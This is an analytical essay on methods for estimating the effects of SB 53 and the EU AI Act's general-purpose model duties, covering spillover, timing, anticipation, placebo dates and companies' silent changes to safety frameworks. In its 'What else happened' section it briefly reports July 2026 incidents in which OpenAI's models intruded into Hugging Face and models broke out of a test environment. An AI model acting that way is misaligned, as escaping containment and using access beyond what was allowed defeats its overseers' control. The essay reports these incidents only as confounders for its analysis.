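Suppose that in both California and Texas, a model refuses 70 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. Over the next year, refusals would have risen by 5 percentage points without SB 53, and the law adds another 10 points in California. If *s* is 0.9, it also adds 9 points in Texas. Refusals rise from 70 to 85 percent in California and from 70 to 84 percent in Texas. Subtracting the Texas increase from the California increase gives an estimated effect of 15 − 14 = 1 point, although the law's real effect in California was 10 points.

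If the estimate has a standard error of 2 points, a researcher using the usual 5 percent significance threshold would detect a 10-point difference almost every time, but a 1-point difference only about 8 percent of the time. We should therefore expect a null result even if the law worked very well.

Dividing the estimate by 1 − *s* would correct for this if *s* were known, but it would also increase the standard error by the same factor. With *s* = 0.9, the estimate goes from 1 point back to 10, and the standard error goes from 2 to 20. Nobody knows *s* exactly, so the size of the effect remains uncertain: the same estimate of 1 point implies an effect of 5 points if *s* is 0.8 and 20 points if it is 0.95.

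Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If a developer responds to SB 53 by trying out its riskier features in other states first, the law makes safety there worse. With *s* = −0.2, a true effect of 10 points would look like 12. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that spillover can bias experimental results in either direction. It pushes the measured difference towards zero if it affects only the comparison group and has the same sign as the treatment's effect. We can therefore treat a positive estimate as conservative only if we can rule out that the law shifted risk to the comparison states.

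The size of *s* depends on the indicator. For disclosure it is essentially 1, because anyone can read a safety framework once it is online. The Transparency Index gives each company a single score, so there are no separate scores for California and Texas to compare. *s* is also essentially 1 for most practices, such as testing a model before release or protecting its weights from theft. Model behaviour can differ a little more between regions, because a company can put different filters or default settings around the same model. Incidents can differ most, but only if the victims are the local users, since someone can use a model in one country to attack a hospital in another.

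If a worldwide release gives Californians and Texans the same model, its behaviour in the two states will follow almost exactly the same path before the law, so the assumption of parallel trends will look unusually sound when a researcher checks it. The trends match because both states depend on the same company's decisions, which is also why the law's effect will reach both. For most AI indicators, a comparison group that fits perfectly before the law should make a researcher more worried about spillover.

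The EU obligations apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so comparing models made in Europe with models made elsewhere doesn't solve this problem.

State laws that start at different times don't help much either. The breach laws covered thousands of organisations, many active in only one state, but the laws in New York and Illinois will bind largely the same few developers as SB 53. Because the laws overlap, New York's may add little to what California's already achieves, and anything it does add will probably reach Texas as well. The effects of Illinois's annual audits will probably spread too, because when an auditor makes a developer fix its testing, users everywhere benefit. Comparing New York with Texas could therefore easily give an estimate of zero even if the law mattered.

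### How far do rules travel?

The best evidence on how much of a law's effect spills over to other places comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Legal scholars call it the "Brussels effect" when companies follow EU rules even where those rules do not bind them.

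Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, looked for this effect on more than 110,000 websites. Many websites contact outside companies whenever a page loads, for example to show advertisements or count visitors, and these companies can then collect personal data. The researchers counted the outside domains that each site contacted, starting a year before the GDPR began to apply and ending six months after. They sorted the sites by the location of the owner and of the audience, and estimated how much the number jumped on the date the law began to apply, allowing for separate trends before and after it.

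| Owner of the website | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside | Outside | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row matters most because it shows that websites with no apparent connection to the EU also cut their contacts with outside companies. A researcher who used them as the comparison group for purely European sites would have estimated an effect of 7.6 − 2.2 = 5.4 percentage points. That estimate was right if something other than the law caused a fall of 2.2 percent everywhere. If the whole 2.2 percent fall was spillover, the true effect was a fall of 7.6 percent, and *s* was about 0.3. The researcher couldn't tell from the subtraction which explanation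 was correct.

Peukert and his colleagues considered other causes of the fall. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had misused Facebook data, broke two months before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May. Contacts with Facebook's servers fell after the news in most groups, but much more steeply after 25 May. New browser features that blocked tracking arrived only in September and October. This timing makes spillover the most plausible explanation for most of the fall, although Peukert and his colleagues say they cannot make strong causal claims without a clear counterfactual. They also had to infer each site's audience from its language, web address and traffic, so the GDPR may have covered some of the sites in the last row.

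The spillover had ended by November 2018, when websites the law didn't cover were contacting more outside domains than just before it applied. The value of *s* can therefore change within months, so two studies of the same law could get different results because they end at different times. The earlier falls came mostly from less popular websites, so they may be weaker evidence about companies as large as the leading AI developers.

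Even so, I would expect AI developers to have a higher *s* than websites for anything they fix during training.

A website can drop a tracker for visitors from one region at little cost, but training and testing a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. Filters and account settings are cheaper to vary by region, so *s* may be no higher for them than it was for websites.

People often argue similarly that California's rules become national practice. This could happen because companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere than to run separate systems, or because other states copy the law. Kesari suggests that the first happened with data breach laws. Companies active in several states may have adapted to the early laws, so later ones had less effect. This is a possible explanation for a pattern in the results, but Kesari did not test it directly.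 The estimates also leave out California's 2003 law, the one most likely to have set a national standard, because there were too few years of data before it.

It is easier to document that states copy each other's laws. By the end of 2009 only five states had no data breach law, and by 2018 every state had one. Each new law shrinks the comparison group, and the last states without a law may be unusual in other ways. New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, so they can no longer be used as states without one.

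The case that companies will apply a state law's requirements nationwide is stronger for AI than the evidence on data breaches alone would suggest. A company cannot publish its safety framework only in California, so the case doesn't depend on companies choosing convenience over lower costs.

### Can a better comparison group help?

The simplest remedy for spillover is to drop the places it reaches, but *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that this is impractical if it reaches most or all of the comparison group. This is usually the case with AI models. A country where the leading models are unavailable might be unaffected, but it would have no comparable indicator to measure.

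Synthetic control can worsen this problem because it gives the most weight to places whose outcomes followed the same path as California's before the law. These may be the places most closely tied to the same companies, so the law could also have affected them more than other comparison places.

Researchers could also add a third difference. Suppose an EU rule covers chatbots' answers about weapons but not their answers about tax. Researchers could calculate the difference-in-differences between the EU and the US for each topic, then subtract one result from the other. This removes anything that changed all answers in one region, such as a new default setting. It doesn't remove spillover, because better answers about weapons would still reach American users. *Three's a crowd* (2026) proposes a correction for designs of this kind. The correction works only if the spillover stays within one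 part of the comparison and some units there remain unaffected, but few such units remain when a model is released worldwide.

If a law or event affects everyone at once, researchers can sometimes compare places where it should matter more with places where it should matter less. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, did this for a data breach at Home Depot, a US home-improvement chain. They wanted to know whether customers punish a company after it discloses a breach, since fear of losing customers is one reason disclosure laws might work. The breach affected the whole chain, and stores of its rival Lowe's could not serve as a comparison group because they might gain the customers Home Depot lost.

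The researchers therefore compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles, where angry customers could easily switch, with 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. Over 20 weeks, they found no sign that sales fell more at the stores near a Lowe's. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of around 15 percent, but the estimate for customer visits makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely.

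A study of AI could use the same idea by comparing products that earn much of their revenue in the EU with products that earn little there. It would measure only how much more the law changed the first group than the second. If a developer applied the same new tests to all its products, the difference would again be close to zero.

### Where regions still differ

Some differences between regions do survive, and each can answer a narrower safety question.

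Companies sometimes launch a product later in the EU or withhold it there. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and the UK in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised privacy concerns. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of models with public weights, but the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU from the versions that can process images. Both cases came before the EU obligations for general-purpose AI, so those obligations did not cause them.

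When a model launches in the US a few months before the EU, researchers can study how it affects the people who can use it. They could, for example, compare complaints about AI-related scams in the two places before the American launch and during the gap. If a law caused the delay, any harm that Europeans avoided in the meantime is part of the law's effect. But the comparison can't show whether the law made the model itself safer. It also misses harm that crosses borders, as when a criminal in the US uses the new model to deceive someone in France. And companies may delay only the products they expect to cause trouble in Europe, so the result would not apply to other launches.

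Delays also confound studies of model behaviour. While Europeans wait for a new model, they use an older one. If the new model refuses more dangerous requests, a same-day comparison will make the EU look less safe than the US, even though the law didn't weaken either model. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same version of a model in both places.

Differences in features are more useful for studying model behaviour. When OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy in April 2023, after the country's privacy regulator had blocked it, the company added an age check for new Italian users. A researcher could test the effect of such measures by creating accounts in two countries and sending identical requests to the same model at the same time, repeating this often enough to average out random variation in the answers. This would show whether a local rule changed what local users can see or do,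 such as whether a child can open an account. The difference between the countries is the part of the effect that stays local, (1 − *s*)*T*. If the answers are identical, the rule may have done nothing, or it may have improved the product everywhere.

A national ban creates the sharpest contrast between places, and Italy's is the best-studied example. The Italian regulator blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and allowed it again on 28 April. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues treat the ban as a natural experiment because Italy imposed it to enforce privacy law, not in response to ChatGPT's economic effects. That makes it less likely that Italy's economy was diverging from other countries' economies before the ban.

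In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. They tracked more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a platform for sharing code, in Italy and three comparison countries (Austria, France and Spain) for four working days before the ban and four after it. On an average day, about 23 percent of users produced something, and the ban had no significant effect on this share overall. Among less experienced users, the share rose by about 2 percentage points, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these users down.

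They also ran two placebo tests, which repeat an analysis where there can be no effect. One test pretended that the ban had started a week earlier, and the other that it had started before Easter in 2022. Neither test produced a similar pattern, so ordinary differences between Italian and other programmers probably don't explain the result.

Yet the findings depend heavily on what researchers measure and for how long. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days. That figure covered releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal over four months and found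 that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. In its data, novices' productivity gained most from having ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the four-day study's result for less experienced users.

Some people in Italy also got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped there, as did the use of Tor, a network that does the same. Such evasion shrinks the measured difference between places, as spillover does when a law affects people outside its reach. If a quarter of Italian users got around the ban, a comparison would show only three quarters of its effect on those who lost access.

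All three papers measured productivity, but researchers could use the same design to study safety. They could check whether Italians published code with fewer security flaws or reported fewer scams during the ban. That would show how much local harm comes from having access to a chatbot. It would not show whether testing or disclosure rules work, because a ban removes the product, while those rules are meant to change how companies build it. The ban could still give a rough upper limit on one kind of benefit. If scams in Italy did not fall when ChatGPT was unavailable, a law that only made ChatGPT safer could hardly have reduced them much over the same few weeks.

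## What can be read from the timing of the EU obligations and SB 53?

If a law applies everywhere a model is sold, researchers can still compare the same developers before and after it. A sudden improvement can't be due to a company's size or home country, which hardly change from one month to the next, but it could be due to something else that happened in the same month.

### Trend, jump and slope

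The usual method is interrupted time series. Researchers measure an indicator at regular intervals, fit a trend to the measurements from before the law, and extend it past the law's date. The extended trend serves as the counterfactual. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method with an equation that we can write as:

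*Y = a + bt + cX + dX(t − t₀) + error*

Here *Y* is the indicator at time *t*, and *t₀* is the law's date. *X* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old trend starts at level *a* and changes by *b* per period. At the law's date the indicator jumps by *c*, and afterwards its slope differs from the old one by *d*. The estimated effect at time *t* is *c + d(t − t₀)*. (The tutorial counts time in the last term from the start of the study. Counting from *t₀* makes *c* the jump on the day of the law.)

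Suppose 40 percent of new models come with published risk test results, and this share rises by 2 points per quarter. Eight quarters later, a law takes effect. The share would be 56 percent on the old trend, but it is 61 percent and then rises by 3 points per quarter. The jump is 5 points and the change in slope is 1 point per quarter. Three quarters after the law takes effect, the observed share is 70 percent, compared with 62 percent on the old trend, so the estimated effect is 5 + 1 × 3 = 8 points.

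The method works well if the law starts on a clear date, the outcome responds quickly and there are plenty of measurements. Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, meets all three conditions. Lopez Bernal and colleagues use 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute heart problems, 36 from before the ban and 23 from after. Their model allows a jump in admissions but no change of slope, because earlier research suggested that the acute effects of tobacco smoke fade quickly. They found a fall of 11 percent, and adjusting for the seasons barely changed it. Even here, they note that a new test for heart damage, which Italian hospitals had been introducing since 2000, could have confounded the result by changing how many cases doctors diagnosed.

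AI indicators have far fewer measurements. The AI Safety Index has had four editions, and the equation has four unknowns. With two editions on each side of a law, the equation would fit any grades perfectly, so there would be no way to estimate the uncertainty of the result. Indicators tied to individual model releases are more promising because every new model adds a measurement.

### Which date counts?

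The equation needs a single *t₀*, but the two laws offer at least seven candidates.

| Date | What happened | Who had most reason to change then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Experts submit the Code of Practice to the Commission | Companies deciding whether to sign |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties apply to newly released models | Companies that obey without a threat of fines |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Companies that need months to prepare |
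| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 applies | Companies that wait for the deadline |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can impose fines | Companies that respond mainly to penalties |
| 24 August 2026 | The EU sends its first formal requests for information | Companies that received one |
| 11 September 2026 | The Commission publicly mentions recalling models | Companies that had doubted the EU would act |

CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the date of the Code. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* reports that the Commission expected providers to work informally with its technical staff after the duties began to apply. Some companies may therefore have changed their practices gradually during that year.

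Even the first formal requests, which have an exact date, did not reach all companies at the same moment. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before enforcement began as very cooperative. Two days after the requests went out, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on them, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It did not send the safety questions to every provider,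 because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

A company in that close contact may have changed its practices long before 24 August. A company that received no letter may have reacted on 26 August, when the news came out, or on 1 September, when Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which date to use for each company.

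Companies also had to guess how seriously the EU would enforce its rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described how small the Commission's evaluation unit was. A sceptical company might have waited until 11 September, when a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

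A researcher who tries all seven dates and publishes the one with the largest jump will often find an effect that isn't real. If the seven tests were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. Tests at neighbouring dates share much of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5 percent. Researchers should therefore choose the date, and whether they expect a jump or a change of slope, before looking at the results.

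### When companies act early

The date a duty begins is not enough to identify a law's effect, because companies know about the duty in advance. Economists often assume "no anticipation", that is, that a law has no effect before it starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation*, point out that this seems true by definition, since causes come before their effects. A duty that began on 1 January 2026 could not itself have changed anything in December 2025, but companies could have acted that month on the news that it was coming.

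*Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015) shows how much anticipation can change an estimate. It examines US states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish wrongdoing. The caps reduce what doctors risk in lawsuits, so they might attract doctors to a state. The number of doctors started to grow well before the caps began. In a model that ignores anticipation, the estimated effect of the caps is 1.1 percent more doctors. When Malani and Reif treated the early growth as anticipation, the estimated effect after adoption rose to between 1.5 and 2.6 percent, with a further effect of 0.9 to 1.9 percent in each of the two years before.

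The simpler model gives too low a figure for two reasons. It leaves out the doctors who came early, and it counts them in the baseline, which makes the later improvement look smaller.

In an interrupted time series, anticipation can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose that without a law, 40 percent of new models would always come with published risk tests. Because companies prepare early, the share is 40, 43 and 46 percent in the three quarters before the law takes effect and 50 percent from then on. A researcher who extends the earlier trend of 3 points per quarter would predict 49 percent in the law's first quarter and 58 percent three quarters later. The observed share is 50 percent in both quarters, so the estimated effect falls from +1 point to −8, although the true effect is +10.

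AI developers appear to have acted early. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks or updated existing ones as American and European deadlines approached. xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The new document's title contains the words "Frontier Artificial Intelligence", which also appear in the name of California's act.

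An improvement that comes before a law may not be a response to it. States may have capped damages because their supply of doctors was already changing, and Malani and Reif have no test that cleanly separates this from anticipation. Similarly, California's legislators wrote SB 53 around frameworks that the main developers already had. To argue for anticipation, researchers need evidence that companies knew about the law and had something to gain by acting early. Malani and Reif showed, for example, that newspapers had discussed the caps years before states adopted them.

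Anticipation can also worsen behavior before a law takes effect. Malani and Reif mention landowners who killed endangered animals on their property before a law could stop them from building there. An AI company might likewise rush out a poorly documented model before a deadline. The indicator would dip just before the law took effect and recover afterward, and the recovery would look like an improvement caused by the law.

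One remedy is to fit the old trend only to data from before companies could expect the law. For SB 53, a researcher could leave out the three months between its signing and its taking effect, although companies could also have followed the bill before it passed. The gap is much longer for the EU obligations, which applied a year after the AI Act entered into force. Leaving out that year would also remove most companies' first frameworks, since seven of the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu collected published their first one in February 2025.

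### What happened to the companies' promises

Zhu's corpus contains 43 framework files, including nine that a company replaced without changing the version label. To compare frameworks before and after SB 53, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

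Some companies' accounts of a revision name the kind of commitment that changed but not the direction. The strict silent revision rate counts these partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't:

*strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes*

*lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. These eight contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. Counting only the silent changes gives the lenient rate of 30 percent, and adding the partly announced ones gives the strict rate of 64 percent. For instance, Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold partly by AI progress at twice the pace of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment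 to keep enabling external research and government access, and this does not appear among the twelve items in its list of changes.

Companies were also less open about changes that weakened a commitment. On the strict reading, 70 percent of these were silent, compared with 52 percent of changes that strengthened one. The share of silent changes differed less by the form of the account, at 70 percent for prose accounts and 61 percent for itemised ones, and with only eight revisions that difference could easily be chance.

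One weakening has an explicit link to regulation. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and explained in its list of changes that it was adjusting the schedule to align with regulatory obligations. Twelve months is also the longest interval that the EU's Code allows between reassessments, so a legal minimum may have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

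One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass of the coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Three fresh runs then led to a second look at 249 disputed rows. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the company had announced. Their agreement scores on the latter were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The strict rate in that sample was 52 and 55 percent by the two models' coding, and 58 percent by Zhu's.

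Coders differed by three to six points, nearly as much as the seven-point rise in the strict rate when SB 53 took effect. The lenient rate rose more, from 23 to 35 percent. Zhu notes that silence did not fall after companies were required to justify their changes, but draws no causal conclusion from three revisions before that date and five after it.

Zhu's counts support this caution. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight revisions as "before". In 11 of these, or 20 percent, the strict rate rises at least as much as it did around SB 53, so a rise of this size would not be unusual even if the law had done nothing.

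Splitting the same counts at the date the EU duties began to apply gives quite different results from splitting them at the date SB 53 became law.

| Dividing date | Strict silent revision rate | Share of changes that weakened a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025, EU duties apply | 56% → 68% | 87% → 70% |
| 29 September 2025, SB 53 signed | 60% → 67% | 80% → 71% |
| 1 January 2026, SB 53 applies | 60% → 67% | 78% → 72% |

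Moving the cutoff date by five months nearly triples the fall in weakening, from 6 points to 16. This is because three revisions, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and xAI's of August and December 2025, then fall on the other side of the cutoff. The comparison can't test the later date in 2026 when fines became possible, because the newest version it includes is from July 2026.

### What else happened

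The two laws took effect only five months apart and bind many of the same companies, so each confounds estimates of the other's effect. A company can also use one document to comply with both. In its December 2025 compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish changes and their justifications within 30 days, in almost the same words as SB 53, but the framework's list of changes refers to "systemic risk", the EU's term. An index published once or twice a year can't show which law prompted such a document.

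A federal order of 11 December 2025 threatened to override state AI laws, according to the California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). This may have weakened the response to SB 53, because companies that expected the law to be overridden had less reason to prepare for it. A small response in January could therefore reflect doubts that the law would survive rather than weak requirements.

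In March 2026 California ordered a plan for vetting companies that sell AI to the state. The vetting would depend partly on how companies explain their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil rights violations, according to *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (California Governor's Office, 2026). The order could raise a company's score on a broad transparency index soon after SB 53 took effect, and that rise could be mistaken for an effect of SB 53. An indicator limited to what companies publish about catastrophic risks would largely avoid this problem, because the order gives them little reason to publish more about those risks.

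Causes are harder to separate in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

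The suspension could distort a study of EU enforcement in two ways. A monthly average of model behaviour would leave out two of the newest models in June and include them again in July, which would change the trend just before 2 August. Every American developer also saw that its own government could withdraw a model within days. If developers strengthened their safeguards as a result, the improvement could appear in August and be mistaken for a response to the EU.

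The effects of the July incidents, especially the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, are the most likely to be mistaken for effects of the law. The incidents became public within weeks of the start of EU enforcement and concerned matters the Commission then asked about, such as security and monitoring. A developer that saw a competitor's models break out of a test environment had good reason to check its own, so we would expect better containment in August 2026 even without the AI Act.

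The incidents may also have made enforcement tougher. Boursorama presents the EU's requests as following them. If an incident led the Commission to question a company, and the company then improved its security, the law did contribute to the improvement. But that would be little evidence of what the same law achieves in a year without such incidents.

In September 2026, alarm over the incidents led California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to order state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order came too late to explain a change in August, but it could easily explain one in October or November, when companies were also answering the EU's letters.

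A study of SB 53 could exclude the summer by stopping at the end of May 2026, and it would still include four of the five later revisions in Zhu's comparison. A study of EU enforcement can't exclude the summer, so it needs to measure something that the incidents gave companies no reason to change. The summary of training data that the AI Act requires is a good candidate, because the Hugging Face intrusion would not lead a company to list its data sources. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none, and Euractiv reports that the Commission wrote to those that had not published one or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If many of these companies published summaries in the weeks after 24 August, while few had done so in the months before, the Commission's letters would be the most plausible cause. Copyright lawsuits could still have contributed, and the result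 would concern disclosure rather than safety.

### Models released on either side of 2 August 2025

Researchers can avoid much of this crowding by comparing models released shortly before and after 2 August 2025, instead of comparing months. Under *Article 111, EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties apply immediately to models released after it, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* confirms. A model from July 2025 and one from September 2025 belong to the same stage of AI development, but their providers had different deadlines.

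A researcher could check both groups on the same day, say 1 July 2026, and count how many models have a training-data summary. Both groups would have been exposed to any new government or scandal between their releases and that day, so such events are much less of a problem than in a time series. If 6 of 30 models released just before the cutoff had a summary and 15 of 30 released just after it did, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 53. With 10 models on each side and the same shares, the interval would run from about −10 to 70. The design can therefore work for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, but hardly for the extra duties on the few most advanced ones.

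This design also works only for indicators specific to a single model. A safety framework usually covers all of a company's models, so it can't differ between a model released in July and one released in September. Even for summaries, the design probably understates the effect, because a company that has to write one for its new model may write one for the old model too. And since the duty will apply to the older models in 2027, the comparison measures the effect of an earlier deadline, not the effect of having the law at all.

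The greatest danger is that companies may have moved releases across the cutoff date. Suppose that companies planned 10 releases for July and 10 for August, with 4 well-documented models in each month, and that the law had no effect on documentation. Three companies then each moved one undocumented model from August to July to gain two more years to comply. July now has 4 documented models out of 13, or 31 percent, and August has 4 out of 7, or 57 percent. The law seems to have raised the documentation rate by 26 percentage points, although it changed only the release dates.

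Researchers can check whether companies moved launches forward to qualify for the extension by counting releases week by week. Unusually many releases in late July and few in early August, compared with the same weeks in other years, would suggest that they had. Researchers could then leave out the models released closest to the cutoff, though this would shrink the sample. Not every company hurried, since OpenAI released GPT-5, its flagship at the time, on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the extension.

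A model's group depends on when it reached the EU market, so a model launched in America in July and in Europe in September belongs to the later group. Updates are hard to classify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 as an upgrade to a model from May, and it belongs to the later group only if it counts as a new model.

Where possible, comparisons should also be between releases from the same company. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card in August. Anyone comparing these two releases to measure the effect of the EU obligations would attribute a difference between the companies to the law.

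The transition rule also allows a check that few laws do. If the law caused the gap between older and newer models, the gap should narrow as August 2027 approaches and providers complete the documents for older models. If the gap stays just as wide, something else probably explains it. But companies may withdraw many of the older models before then, so researchers should record now which documents each one has.

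SB 53 creates a similar cutoff, because it requires transparency reports only for frontier models released on or after 1 January 2026. Very few models pass the law's computing threshold, though, so a comparison of models released before and after that date could only be a set of case studies.

### Dates on which no law began

Researchers can also run placebo tests, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did for Italy's ChatGPT ban. An obvious placebo date is 29 September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill on advanced AI. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later, so both dates fall at the same point in the yearly cycle of product launches. If an indicator rose by 8 points around the signing of SB 53 and by 7 around the veto, SB 53 probably explains little of the 8-point rise.

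Anthropic published a major revision of its framework on 15 October 2024, sixteen days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The revision contained 79 material changes, and 47 of the 57 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The earlier version committed Anthropic to pause or delay its models if safety measures fell behind, while the revision committed it to act promptly to reduce the risk. If Newsom had signed the bill, a researcher might well have blamed it for these changes.

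The veto is a flawed placebo, though. Companies had reason to prepare for SB 1047 until Newsom rejected it, so the veto may have changed their behaviour by removing a law they expected. If they relaxed afterwards, the indicator would fall at the placebo date because of legislation, which a placebo date should exclude. The California Governor's Office (2024) also announced other AI measures alongside the veto, including a study of the risks to water systems.

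A better test therefore uses many placebo dates and ranks the real date among them. Luck alone would make the jump at SB 53's date larger than the jumps at 19 placebo dates one time in 20, which meets the usual 5 percent threshold. Each date needs its own stretch of data, because dates a week apart would mostly test the same measurements again. The first framework, Anthropic's, dates from September 2023, and the EU duties applied 23 months later, which leaves room for only three separate periods of six months. Even if the real jump were larger than all three placebo jumps, luck alone would produce that result one time in four.

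Placebo dates are much more useful for indicators that researchers can measure every week, such as the share of newly uploaded models that come with risk-test results. Two years of weekly data contain about 26 separate four-week periods, enough for a test at the 5 percent level. Such a test could show that a jump in August 2026 was unusually large, but not whether the July incidents or the EU's new powers caused it.

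## Can developers that a law binds be compared with those it does not?

Comparing developers that a law binds with those it does not might separate the effect of EU enforcement from that of the July 2026 incidents. A comparison over time can't, because both reached the companies within weeks of each other. If the incidents alarmed every developer equally and a law bound only some of them, subtracting one group's change from the other's would cancel out the effect of the alarm. This is difference-in-differences again, with companies in place of states. It needs covered and uncovered developers that would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers could group developers by whether they meet SB 53's thresholds, whether they signed the EU's Code of Practice, or whether they are American or Chinese.

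### Who falls under SB 53?

SB 53 imposes its full duties only on large frontier developers, those that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in revenue. Some reporting duties also apply to frontier developers that earn less, so comparing the two groups would measure only the effect of the additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

Companies below the compute threshold are exempt from these duties whatever their revenue. IBM's revenue is far above $500 million, but the company told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. That is far too little to pay for the 10^26 operations that would meet the threshold.

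It is harder to say who is above the threshold. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but the same article puts every current model below 10^26 operations, which would mean the law covers nobody. Outsiders can't easily settle this because only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM and Writer (which builds models for businesses), disclosed how much computing their final training run took. The companies with the largest training runs, by outside estimates, were the most secretive about them.

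Researchers could instead look for companies that treat themselves as covered. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's compliance framework describes how the company detects and reports incidents under both California's law and the AI Act. But a company that publishes nothing similar may be exempt, or it may be covered and not have disclosed it. Putting companies in the wrong group makes the law's effect look smaller. If a quarter of the companies in each group belong in the other, the measured difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 times the true effect, so an effect of 10 points looks like 5.

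Even with a perfect list, the two groups differ in ways that affect how their indicators change over time. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan's team suggests that these customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Several developers of large models have reasons to disclose less, since they face copyright lawsuits over their training data and may see their computing power as a competitive advantage.

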